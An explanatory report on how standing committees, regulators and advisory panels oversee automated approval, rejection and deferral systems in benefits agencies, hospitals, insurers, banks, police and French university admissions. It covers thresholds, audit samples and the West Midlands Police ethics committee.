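# Standing committees that oversee automated approvals, rejections and deferrals

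## How automated systems approve, reject or defer cases, and what an oversight committee does

Banks, benefit agencies, hospitals and online platforms often receive more cases than their staff can read, so they use software that approves some, rejects others and defers the rest to a person. A standing committee is a permanent body that keeps checking such a system while an organisation (the operator) uses it. For example, the *Analytics Oversight Committee (AOC)* at UC Davis Health, a Californian hospital system, assesses the safety, accuracy, fairness and supporting evidence of models meant for real-time or near-real-time clinical decisions.

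### Two thresholds, three outcomes

Automated systems usually start by scoring each case. A model compares the case with past ones and estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability that, say, a payment is fraudulent or an applicant ineligible. A threshold is a cut-off score at which the outcome changes. A system with one threshold approves or rejects every case automatically, while a system with two sends the cases that score between them to people. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) calls this a double-threshold policy. Fraud departments work the same way, with "approve", "review" and "block" as the outcomes, as *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes.

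A hypothetical benefits agency receives 100,000 applications a year. Its system scores each one by the chance that the applicant is ineligible, so a low score favours the applicant.

| Score | Outcome | Cases a year | Possible error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 or below | Approval | 70,000 | Wrong approval |
| Between 0.05 and 0.90 | Deferral | 20,000 | Needless deferral |
| 0.90 or above | Rejection | 10,000 | Wrong rejection |

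An automated approval or rejection is wrong if correctly applying the agency's rules would have led to the opposite decision. A needless deferral sends a caseworker a case that the system could safely have decided, which takes up the caseworker's time and makes the applicant wait.

If the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about five in every hundred applicants who score 0.05 are ineligible, the thresholds limit the expected errors to 3,500 wrong approvals and 1,000 wrong rejections a year. There would be fewer in practice, because many cases score far from the cut-offs. To keep their mathematics simple, Muric and Minton assume perfect calibration and a human reviewer who never errs, but an overseer cannot assume either.

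An error rate also depends on its denominator. If 2,100 of the agency's approvals are wrong, that is 3% of all approvals, but 12% of ineligible applicants if there were 17,500 of them. Deng uses the first kind of rate, the share of an automated outcome that is wrong. A risk limit is also this kind of rate, set as the highest that an automated outcome may have.

Moving a threshold changes the mix of errors. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, discuss a single cut-off for marking a case "high risk". Lowering it produces more false alarms and fewer misses, and nobody can pick the best level without weighing the harm each kind of error does to society. When there are separate thresholds for approval and rejection, moving one also changes how many cases staff must review. If the agency raises its rejection threshold from 0.90 to 0.95, its least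 certain rejections become deferrals, so wrong rejections fall and the queue grows, while automatic approvals stay the same. Extra human review also has diminishing returns. Muric and Minton show that, when the aim is overall accuracy, a reviewer adds most at a score of 0.5, where the system does no better than guessing, and progressively less towards either end. In their own record-matching software, most scores were close to 0 or 1, and roughly the same pattern lets the invented agency automate 80% of its cases.

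Besides a middling score, a system may defer a case because its estimate is too uncertain or its models disagree. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built a system for kidneys from deceased donors. Under US policy, these kidneys are offered to patients in waiting-list order unless staff depart from it to place an organ before it deteriorates. The system estimates the chance that a kidney will be accepted within the first 100 offers, calculates an uncertainty range for that estimate, and recommends an allocation route only when the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. On 21,574 kidneys from past records, it resolved 93.5% and deferred 6.5%. Of the 1,393 deferrals, 1,043 occurred because both of its models were uncertain and 350 because the models gave opposite answers.

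A more complex model was right about 70% of the time on the deferred kidneys, but only about 65% of the time on the kidneys where one of the two models had been confident and the system had gone ahead. The deferred cases were therefore not all the hardest ones, and some of the deferrals may have been needless, though few people would call automation safe at 70% accuracy.

The kidney study also lacked a record of the correct decisions. Its records show what transplant staff did, which may differ from what they should have done, so Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare the system's 113 decision rules with medical literature. The agent recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. A benefits agency is better placed to check its decisions because a reviewer can decide a case again using the agency's written eligibility rules.

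### One quarterly meeting

The agency's committee reviews audit samples, hears complaints, examines flagged cases and changes thresholds. In April it meets to look at the first quarter, when the system approved 17,500 applications, rejected 2,500 and deferred 5,000.

The committee first draws an audit sample, a random set of decisions, each with a known probability of selection, that reviewers decide again. Because the probabilities are known, the committee can use a few hundred files to estimate error rates across thousands. This quarter, reviewers found that 12 of 400 approvals (3%) and 18 of 200 rejections (9%) were wrong. The agency's risk limits are 5% for approvals and 10% for rejections, so at first sight both pass.

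But a different random draw would have given different figures. The committee therefore looks at the upper confidence limit, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with the sample. At 95% confidence (a method that sets the limit too low in no more than one sample in twenty), this is about 4.8% for approvals and 13% for rejections. Approvals still pass. For rejections, the best estimate is that 225 people were wrongly turned away in the quarter, but the sample is also reasonably compatible with 325. The committee therefore cannot tell whether the system kept to the 10% limit. A larger sample would narrow the gap between the best estimate and the upper confidence limit.

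Deng works through a similar record with real online payments and simulated audits. Of 6,643 audited payments with low fraud scores, 85 were fraudulent, about 1.3%. The upper limit on the fraud rate was 1.9%, well above the observed rate despite the many audits, because Deng's limit has to hold for every threshold and date tested at once. It was still below the 2% risk limit, so the procedure allowed automatic approval. Automatic blocking stayed off because no threshold for it had enough evidence. Of that day's 3,267 payments, the system approved 2,777 and people decided 490. Auditors checked another 308, so the audit made up well over a third of the human work. The outcomes, hidden when the procedure made its choice, later showed fraud in 1.5% of the approvals.

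Public agencies already review samples of both approvals and refusals. Under eCFR's *§ 275.10 Scope and purpose*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, each state reviews a sample of households that receive food benefits through the SNAP programme and a second sample of households that it has refused or cut off. For the second group, eCFR's *§ 275.13 Review of negative cases* has reviewers determine whether the state's decision was correct. One method in the eCFR for sizing the first sample sets a minimum of between 300 and 1,020 cases a year, depending on caseload. The monthly work is modest. West Virginia OIG's *June 2025 Report* (2025), from the state's inspector general, lists 79 reviews of current recipients and 52 of refusals and terminations. Eight of the 79 remained incomplete because the recipient or a third party did not cooperate, so even a random sample can lose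 cases. These reviews judge a state's decisions in general, so they offer a working model of an audit sample but no evidence on whether software decides well.

A sample also becomes less reliable over time because of drift, which is change in the cases or their outcomes. If a large local employer changed its wage reports in February, for example, the January files would show how the system handled different data. Engstrom and Ho list changes in claimants, regulated parties and officials as sources of drift. Deng proves that audits of past cases cannot guarantee today's error rate without some assumption about how much it may have changed. Without that assumption, the same records are consistent with a system that now errs in every automated case or in none.

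The committee next reviews complaints. During the quarter, 120 rejected applicants appealed and 30 won, an overturn rate of 25%. This rate can't be used to estimate how many rejections are wrong overall, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. But nine of the 30 worked for the employer with the new wage reports, a pattern that a random sample of 200 could easily have missed. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends tracking reported errors and complaints alongside the number of times staff override a system, according to *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* on the trade site Insurance Thought Leadership.

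Staff then present the flagged cases, which they picked because they are extreme, unusual or potentially very harmful. In one, the system rejected a family with a score of 0.99, although the agency had supported them for six years. The family's file contains another household's income. Because staff chose the case deliberately, the committee can't use it to estimate an error rate, but it does reveal a fault in how the agency merges records.

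Finally, the committee raises the rejection threshold to 0.95 until the agency has repaired its wage data. If 700 of the quarter's rejections scored between 0.90 and 0.95, the higher threshold would have sent caseworkers 5,700 files instead of 5,000. It would not have helped the family whose case scored 0.99. A threshold protects people only when the system is unsure about them. The system can still reject a case with a confident score based on the wrong file, so the committee also has to ask the agency to repair the data.

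Members need not be engineers to make such a choice. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a "control panel" that shows the likely effects of different settings in ordinary terms and converts a manager's preferred balance into the system's parameters. According to the paper, off-the-shelf software for this was at an early stage.

### Case checks, one-off audits and appeals

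Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which people monitor results in aggregate and retrain or redesign the system. A committee mostly does systemic oversight, unlike a radiologist who corrects a single scan report. Its review usually comes too late to help the applicants whose cases it samples, unless the agency reopens those cases, but it can see patterns that no caseworker could see from a single file. A human check on every case can also easily become a formality. Engstrom and Ho point to officials with crushing caseloads and production quotas, who are strongly tempted to ratify the model's answer.

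A one-off audit can examine a system in more depth than a committee does. Caetano and colleagues recommend independent technical audits because people find it hard to criticise their own work, and because directors without technical training can rely on an auditor's checks much as they rely on audited accounts. But an audit describes the system as it was on the day of the audit. The February wage reports would have invalidated part of an audit from the previous autumn.

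Lawmakers have often preferred appeals as a safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policy documents, 20 of which restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Of 19 policies considered in that group, 12 explicitly give people a right to human review of such decisions. However, an appeal corrects only one person's case. Engstrom and Ho observe that when a disability claimant in the United States wins in court, the court reverses that denial, but a systematic fault in the software can continue to produce other denials.

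### From advice to the power to stop

Committees differ widely in what they may do with a finding. The board that Engstrom and Ho propose for federal agencies would review decision tools and recommend changes. Its members could include senior staff, academics and outside groups such as disability-rights organisations. Engstrom and Ho concede that the board might struggle with operational detail and might have little information unless the tools were also monitored in some other way. They separately propose a method that would provide some of that information, in which the agency would have staff decide a random set of cases as usual, without the tool, and compare the results. Caetano and colleagues suggest a governance committee whose charter sets out who is accountable and how the committee can take problems to senior management.

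Stronger powers act on the system directly. In hospital examples from Gaube and colleagues, a governance committee limits a diagnostic tool to certain patient groups, a compliance officer orders retraining based on patient reports, and a clinical lead suspends the tool for conditions it handles badly. Changing a threshold is a relatively light measure because nobody has to rebuild the model. Stopping the system is the most drastic. At the invented agency, it would send all 100,000 applications to staff who now decide 20,000, so a committee with the power to stop the system may hesitate to use it.

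States also have a financial reason to reduce payment errors. USDA (2026), the federal department responsible for SNAP, put the programme's national payment error rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%, counting both underpayments and overpayments. States at or above 6% must file a plan to correct the causes. They will also have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of their benefit costs, in most cases from as early as October 2027.

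There are five competing views on who should hold such powers. The first is to leave oversight with the operator, whose staff know the system and can alter it. The second is to have an independent committee that advises in public and relies on publicity where it cannot give orders. The third is to let an outside body change or stop the system. The fourth is to appoint a temporary outside monitor, with numerical targets for the operator to meet. The fifth is to make audit evidence decisive, so that the system may automate only what recent samples support. Critics of all five reply that a committee can make a system look respectable when nobody should be using it. The disputes are about what random samples reveal about a system's errors, what complaints and unusual cases add, who should choose the thresholds, and what makes an operator act on its overseers' findings.

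## The case for oversight by the organisation that runs the system

When the invented benefits agency's wage data went wrong in February, its own staff had the best chance of noticing. Caseworkers saw the odd files first, the engineers knew how the software merged records, and a manager could have raised the rejection threshold the same afternoon. An outside body would have had to request the files, learn the eligibility rules and persuade someone at the agency to act. During that time, the system would have kept rejecting almost 200 people a week, about 17 of them wrongly at the 9% error rate reviewers found.

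The operator can also see the effects of its corrections. If a higher threshold sends caseworkers more files than they can handle, their manager knows within days and can change it again or bring in more staff. The case for oversight by the operator rests on data, expertise and speed, and it is strong wherever the operator wants to find its own mistakes.

### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues offer a way to test that case. They describe three layers of oversight: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of overall results, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. At the agency, a lawyer might handle compliance by checking that rejection letters give the required reasons. People in one layer can pass on a problem that they can't solve. For example, a caseworker who reverses single rejections might tell the analyst who tracks the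 error rate that the same employer keeps appearing in these cases. One person may also work in two layers. A radiologist can correct a faulty report and then tell the software's maintainers that such faults are common.

One organisation can do all of this, or several can share it. Gaube and colleagues put more weight on whether the overseers can do the job. Overseers need relevant information, and they must notice the warning signs in it and interpret them correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and a practical way to do so without too great a burden. An operator has a clear advantage in information, because it holds the logs, and in practicality, because it controls the software. Its willingness to intervene is less certain. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward staff for accepting the system's outputs quickly.

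The framework comes as a template, with worked examples for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, writing down who did what exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. It is useful to discover that risk on paper, but nobody measured whether an organisation that fills in the template makes fewer errors.

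### Hospital committees for clinical algorithms

Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, has an Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight Committee, which is responsible for keeping a registry of Duke's clinical algorithms and evaluating them at checkpoints from development or purchase through to routine use. The algorithms advise clinicians, who still make the decisions, so the committee's work differs from that of a body overseeing automatic rejections. But both must check software that is already in use.

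According to Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*, the medical school's vice dean for data science and the chief quality officer of Duke's health technology arm jointly chair the committee. Its members include the chairs of its subcommittees on regulation, on evaluation, and on implementation and monitoring, as well as leaders from nursing and innovation. This shows the operator's advantage in expertise, since the people who judge an algorithm include those who know how a ward will use it.

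The committee has the most power before launch. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes Duke's four-phase framework. In one phase, silent evaluation, a model runs on current patients without influencing their care, so errors can be found before they cause harm. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* compares the framework's checkpoints to regulatory stop points.

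Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022) reported in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality* that Duke had 52 models under governance, after starting in January 2021. One committee can evidently keep track of dozens of tools. But the figure measures workload, and to judge whether the committee works, a reader would need to know how many faults it found after launch and how fast.

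There is some reason to doubt Duke's monitoring of systems after launch. *AEGIS*, a paper that proposes an automated alternative, classes that monitoring as periodic human review and lists its method of detecting drift as "not specified". The alternative compares new data with old, checks a model's performance against fixed minimums, and sorts each updated version into approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection. In a trial on sepsis prediction, the sixth round received only conditional approval because the data had diverged between sites, and the seventh went to clinical review because performance had fallen. This assessment of Duke's monitoring comes from the designers of a competing approach, who had an interest in finding gaps in it. Still, a committee that relies on periodic review can miss changes that begin between reviews.

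Duke has overseen Sepsis Watch, its own sepsis tool, more closely. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how Duke set up a separate committee of administrative, medical and nursing leaders to monitor the tool's effectiveness. Staff also interviewed users, held group discussions and took written comments through the tool's web application. Clinicians helped design the evaluation that would inform any decision to keep or drop the tool. An outsider would struggle to reproduce this kind of contact with users, but it brings in complaints from clinicians, not patients.

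The University of Wisconsin's health system has a similar structure, with a steering committee drawn from several disciplines and a subcommittee for each project. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues describe it in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*. The committee wants each model, including those from outside vendors, to be tested on the hospital's own live data, and wants clinicians to review the results. It also looks at practical measures such as how often a tool raises an alarm.

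The committee does not review models that have no clear connection to clinical care. Liao and colleagues give the example of a financial model that predicts whether a patient will pay. There may be good reasons to leave such a model to another department, and clinicians have no special insight into it. But a patient might think that a prediction about their ability to pay deserves scrutiny too, and here the operator decides which tools its committee sees.

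The best evidence that operators can correct faults quickly concerns a simpler kind of software, the pop-up alerts that interrupt clinicians as they work. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes how a hospital screened a large number of alerts using its existing governance structure and built-in analysis tools, at no extra cost. An expert panel reviewed most of them in one session. The team then chose an alert about mismatched infection-isolation orders because its performance had been changing, traced the causes to institutional habits and culture as well as design, and made targeted improvements. The work took a few months and fitted the hospital's quarterly governance meetings. An outside body would be unlikely to find the cultural causes that quickly. However, the team chose only one alert to repair, so the study doesn't show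 how many faulty ones remained.

Software could shorten the cycle further. Joseph (2025), in *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI*, sketches a daily or weekly check that compares a model's accuracy and incoming data with a baseline. If a measure moves too far, the check alerts the data scientists and the clinician responsible, and if patient safety is at stake, it restores an earlier version or withdraws the model from live use. Joseph's two pilots, of a length-of-stay predictor and a radiology aid, provide little evidence on whether such a check catches faults in time.

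### Utilization management committees in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurers' versions of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. Many require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. Prior authorisation is much closer to the benefits agency's approvals and rejections, and the law requires a committee for it.

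A federal regulation, 42 CFR 422.137, allows an insurer to apply prior authorisation and similar controls only if its utilization management committee has approved the policies behind them. The plan's medical director leads the committee. Most members must be practising physicians, including at least one who is independent of the insurer and free of conflicts of interest. The committee must review every such policy at least once a year, compare it with traditional Medicare's coverage rules and current clinical guidelines, remove controls that are no longer warranted, and record its reasons in writing. The rule does not apply to traditional Medicare, where the government is testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in its WISeR pilot.

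The annual review covers only policies, so a committee can approve a sensible rule for stays in a rehabilitation hospital and never learn that the insurer's software is applying it to the wrong patients. Someone has to reread a sample of the denials to find that out.

A later addition to the regulation required insurers, from 2025, to analyse each year how prior authorisation affected enrollees with low incomes or disabilities compared with other enrollees, and to publish the results on their websites. It also required the committee to include someone with expertise in health equity. In November 2025, the agency that runs Medicare proposed repealing these requirements.

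### Model-risk governance in banks

US bank regulators have long asked banks to check their own models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the other two federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaces guidance from 2011. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

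The bank regulators' central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. Those experts need relevant knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on their findings. The regulators do not require a committee. A bank may use one or a validation team, because the regulators consider the rigour of the review more important than how the bank is organised. They also do not set a meeting schedule, and the frequency of monitoring depends on the model's importance and how often new data arrive.

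A bank following the guidance normally validates a model before first using it and then keeps comparing its outputs with what happened. If the results fall outside limits the bank has set, it may adjust the model, recalibrate it or build a new one. The regulators also warn of conflicts of interest, such as when a model's developers and validators have different incentives. Internal auditors can check whether the whole arrangement is rigorous.

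Internal oversight works better for wrong approvals than for wrong rejections. The regulators define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and a bank can count its losses when a borrower defaults. An applicant whom the bank wrongly rejects never gets the chance to repay, so the bank has no outcome to compare with the prediction, and even a diligent model-risk team may know very little about the good borrowers the bank refused.

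The guidance also leaves out systems built only from fixed rules, because it covers statistical models, and it excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act with some autonomy). The OCC bulletin that announced it, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the regulator's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, including an appendix on compliance. Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, objected in August that excluding generative and agentic AI leaves banks to govern their riskiest and least understood systems themselves. It added that lenders must by law give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, however complex the model. It also argued that comparing outcomes between groups is often the only way to detect discrimination, because models often discriminate through data that look neutral.

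On 4 November the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, who inspect national banks. The framework has sixteen components, from permitted uses to internal audit. It calls all AI "super intelligence", though it mainly concerns generative and agentic systems. The April guidance still covers ordinary credit-scoring models.

NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that Better Markets said the OCC's framework ignores the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and leaves banks to work out for themselves what AI means for fair lending. The group also said that the OCC had neglected the responsibility of boards and senior managers, and had been inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

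Some of this criticism goes too far. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework mentions boards and senior managers and has a compliance component, in which the OCC acknowledges that opaque systems can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the law. The charge of inconsistency is stronger, because the OCC does not require banks to define a separate appetite for AI risk, yet suggests that their boards may establish one. The framework creates no enforceable standards, so it supports banks that want to test their rejections for discrimination but does not compel others to do so.

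### The conflict of interest, and whether inspection cures it

An operator that oversees itself can profit from the errors it is supposed to find. An insurer saves money when its software wrongly denies a treatment and the patient doesn't appeal. A bank loses little by refusing one good borrower among thousands. Even a public agency has a budget, and its managers may have staked their reputations on the system. A committee acting in good faith can still neglect these errors if it spends its meetings on the ones that cost the organisation money.

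The usual reply is that regulators inspect the overseers, and in banking there is some evidence for it. Sexton (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* that the OCC and the Federal Reserve have been asking banks hard questions about AI. Harker (2026), who used to head the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools for making sure these systems operate safely. Regulators can still act against a bank that breaks the law, or whose poor control of its models amounts to an unsafe practice.

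But attention from examiners does not prove that banks correct their models in response. Bank examinations are confidential, so outsiders can't count how often a question led to a new threshold or a second look at rejected applicants. The regulators have also given up some of their leverage. Under the April guidance, a bank that ignores the advice will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop other recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. The *Comment letter* from the Woodstock Institute, an advocacy group, opposes an OCC proposal to raise the asset threshold for certain risk-management requirements from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would cut the number of banks covered from 45 to four.

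European law ties the operator's own monitoring more closely to an outside authority. Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, a deployer (the Act's term for an operator) must monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions and keep its logs for at least six months. High-risk uses include credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national authority. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law. The Act, passed in 2024, originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

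A deployer still has to notice a danger before it can report it, so a regulator that waits for reports will receive the fewest from the deployers that check their systems least carefully.

The SNAP food-benefit programme has a tougher form of inspection. States review their own decisions, much as a bank validates its own models, but they must follow federal sampling rules and will lose money if their payment error rate is high. However, that rate covers only households that receive benefits, so it does not rise when a state wrongly turns a family away.

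## The case for an independent committee that advises in public

Outside advisers gain nothing when a benefits agency wrongly turns a family away. Suppose its committee consisted of a statistician, a welfare lawyer, a former caseworker and two local residents, none of them on the agency's payroll. They would read the audit results and publish the changes they recommend. The agency's director would still decide, but if the director kept a rejection threshold that the committee had called too low, any journalist or claimant could read the advice and ask why.

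Supporters of this model prefer advice to orders partly on democratic grounds. How many wrong rejections to accept in return for a shorter queue is a political question as well as a technical one, so they want it decided by elected officials, whom voters can remove, rather than by statisticians. Advisers can also ask whether the tool should exist at all, while a body that gives orders has to stay within its legal remit. And an operator has less to fear from showing advisers a half-finished idea, and changes are easiest to make at that stage.

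Officials can ignore advice. Two committees, one for a British police force and one for French university admissions, have public records long enough to show how often officials do so.

### The West Midlands Police committee

West Midlands Police, the force for Birmingham and the surrounding area, set up a Data Analytics Lab in 2018 to build its own predictive and planning tools. The new West Midlands Police Ethics Committee was to give independent advice on the lab's work to the Chief Constable, who runs the force, and to the Police and Crime Commissioner, the elected official who oversees it (*Terms of Reference*, 2019). The main study of the committee's work, *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024), describes it as the first specialist committee of its kind in UK policing.

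The members include lay people and academics in law, computer science, safeguarding and ethics, alongside representatives of the police and the Commissioner. They meet in private every three months. The Commissioner's office provides the secretariat and publishes most of the papers and minutes, leaving out sensitive material. The committee has no budget or powers of its own.

The lab sends the committee a briefing paper before a meeting. Its data scientists then present the project, sometimes with the officer who will be responsible for using it, and answer questions. After they leave, the committee chooses from six kinds of advice. It can recommend approval, approval with minor changes, approval with major changes, or rejection, or it can ask for more information. If the project is already in use, it can advise the force to continue or change course, which could mean stopping the project.

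Most of the lab's tools inform officers and do not approve or reject anyone. The committee's record is therefore evidence about whether advice changes a tool, but it provides little evidence about how many wrong decisions the committee prevents.

### One tool from 2019 to 2024

The lab's Integrated Offender Management tool is for officers who supervise known offenders. One part calculates a harm score from how recent, frequent and severe a person's crimes are, along with drug misuse and police intelligence. The other predicts whether the person will commit a high-harm crime in the next two years, and flags anyone who scores at least 0.6.

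When the lab brought the model to the committee in 2019, members asked whether any of its inputs could indirectly reveal a person's ethnicity. The lab ran a statistical test and reported that none could. Members also objected to stop-and-search records, since officers stop some groups far more than others. The lab removed the searches that had found nothing, and a police interviewee told Oswald and colleagues that the model's accuracy did not suffer.

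The committee's influence on another change is less clear. One member remembered advising the lab to use data only on people the police had charged with an offence, not on suspects. But someone from the lab or the police said the model was designed that way from the start, and the minutes and briefing papers suggest that it had never included people who were only suspects. Interviews about influence are prone to this kind of mistake, though in this case there happened to be documents to check them against.

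In 2022 the lab evaluated the model's performance between September 2021 and April 2022. Its accuracy was 92%, but its precision, the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly, was 38%. Both figures can be true because few offenders go on to high-harm crime. The model flagged 75% of those who did and correctly left 93% of the others unflagged. Together, the figures imply that about 54 in every 1,000 offenders went on to high-harm crime, and that the model flagged about 40 of them and wrongly flagged about 66 other people. Measured in the same way as the benefits agency's wrong rejections, the model's error rate was 62%.

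The model's precision had fallen since the first tests, a sign of possible drift. Oswald and colleagues found no comment on the fall in the minutes of the November 2022 meeting, where the lab presented its evaluation, or of later meetings. Members may have discussed it without the secretary recording it. Still, the lab's own data scientists found the change and rebuilt the model, and early results showed much better precision. Offender managers were not using the predictions much, though the predictions may have affected borderline cases.

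The lab's evaluation also recommended adding data on suspects, partly because offender managers already used it. The committee was uneasy and asked for a case study and an account of the possible harms. In June 2024, the lab presented two examples in which suspect data would have raised a person's harm score sooner. According to the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee's *Ethics Committee- Formal Group Meeting* (2024), the chair asked whether the higher score would have changed how officers managed the person. The presenter replied that this depended on many factors, but the score should have helped the team identify the risk earlier. Another member asked how often that would happen, and the lab could not say because checking each case would take too many resources.

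Members also worried about the presumption of innocence and asked when the tool might flag someone on suspicion alone. The two sides were still discussing this when Oswald and colleagues finished their study. The committee's annual report for 2024/25 does not mention the tool, so a member of the public who had followed the argument for five years would not learn its outcome there.

### The 2024 evaluation

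Marion Oswald of Northumbria University, who had chaired the committee from the start, led the study, and another of the researchers was also a committee member. The team interviewed 26 people: ten committee members, six people from the lab and the police, and ten representatives of community groups. They also analysed the published minutes and papers and looked at two of the lab's tools directly. Colleagues with no direct link to the committee chose which committee members and which people from the lab and the police to interview, and analysed those interviews. But of the two researchers on the committee, one helped with recruitment, data collection and the sessions that refined the study's themes, and the other did much of the writing.

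Many interviewees thought the advice made a difference. One police representative could not think of a recommendation they had decided not to act on. The committee also helped to end a national project to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife. The lab had presented the system as having 54% success, and members kept replying that this was not good enough. The developers then found a coding error, and the true figure was much lower. A police interviewee said that they shelved the project partly because of the committee.

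Some of the committee's influence came before any meeting. The lab's staff would tell colleagues that they were not prepared to put an idea to the committee in its current form. The minutes don't record this, so counting accepted recommendations may understate what the committee does.

Others were less satisfied. One committee member said the lab sometimes revised a project without fixing the problem that members had raised. A police interviewee complained that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for the committee's permission, although the decision belonged to the Chief Constable. If that is right, the committee had gained something close to a veto, which weakens the democratic argument for advice.

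The most serious gap the study found was in oversight after launch. The committee had no rule for when a tool in use should come back for review, and updates arrived ad hoc. One member said that after approving a project they never really went back to ask how officers had used it, or whether it had targeted the wrong people. Another could not rule out that some projects had gone ahead without anyone telling the committee. The committee's sixth kind of advice, on projects in use, has little value if those projects do not come back for review.

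No public document showed whether the force had followed the committee's advice on each project. The committee often gave no reasons for its recommendations, and the lab had occasionally worked on the wrong concern as a result. Some community representatives did not know what the committee was for. Oswald and colleagues recommended agreed triggers for bringing tools already in use back to the committee, a record of what each piece of advice changed, and an annual report.

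The criticisms are more credible than the praise, because a chair has no obvious motive to invent faults in their own committee. The praise rests mainly on interviews with people who took part, and nobody knows how the tools would have turned out without the committee. However, the stop-and-search change also appears in the force's briefing papers.

### The panel since 2024, and plans for a national body

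The committee is now called the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel, and it has begun to publish the kind of report the study recommended. Its *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes a chatbot that answers calls to 101, the police non-emergency number. After members raised concerns, the force began telling callers they were not talking to a real person and redesigned the system so that callers could bypass the chatbot and reach a person. The panel also reviewed a model meant to predict which people involved in past stalking cases would commit or suffer serious harm. Members feared many false positives and false negatives, and asked the lab to bring the model back after more work.

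The panel wrote this account itself for the Commissioner's governance board. It cites the 2024 study's praise but leaves out the criticism about live tools. The panel did recommend regular ethical audits, but the annual report contains no timetable for re-examining tools in use.

In reply to an information request in December 2025, West Midlands Police said it was using four machine-learning models and referred the requester to the panel's published papers for details of its projects. The force therefore relies on the panel for part of its public record. The panel may need a new host, because the Police and Crime Commissioner's office runs its secretariat and the government announced in November 2025 that it would abolish police and crime commissioners in May 2028.

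Few other forces have anything similar. Most of the 43 in England and Wales have an ethics committee, but *A national advisory body for ethics in policing* (2024) reports that, according to a representative of the country's police chiefs, these usually lack the technical knowledge to judge a data project. The paper is by the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, a panel of unpaid experts who advise the Home Office, and in it the group offered to judge such projects nationally. It proposed a pilot from April 2024 and an evaluation in April 2025 to decide whether to make the arrangement permanent. Advice of this kind is cheap, and the group spent £4,351 between May 2021 and June 2022.

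A national body would save each of the 43 forces from having to recruit its own statisticians, and could pass on what one force had learned to the others. But it would be further from the officers who use the tools, and even the local West Midlands committee struggled to find out how officers used them. In January 2026 the government announced a national centre, Police.AI, to develop and test AI tools for police forces. If more tools come from the centre, local panels will more often see them only after someone else has made the main design choices.

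### France's committee for Parcoursup

Parcoursup is the French platform for applying to almost all first-year courses in higher education. More than a million people used it in 2025. Staff on each course rank the applicants, often using software to help sort the files. A national algorithm adjusts the rankings for quotas, such as a minimum share of students on bursaries, and sends out offers. The other ranked applicants wait, and move up only as others drop out. This is not a deferral, because nobody reconsiders their case. Selective courses can also refuse applicants outright.

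When Parcoursup replaced an earlier platform in 2018, the minister for higher education presented its ethics and scientific committee partly as an answer to complaints that the old system had worked without human intervention, according to AFP's *Un comité scientifique et éthique pour Parcoursup* (2018). The committee would advise and raise the alarm. Under the Education Code, reproduced in the file for the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2020-834 QPC* (2020), it watches over the legal and ethical principles of both the national procedure and the courses' own methods of examining applications, and proposes ways to make them more transparent. Members are unpaid, and the minister decides how many there are and how the committee works.

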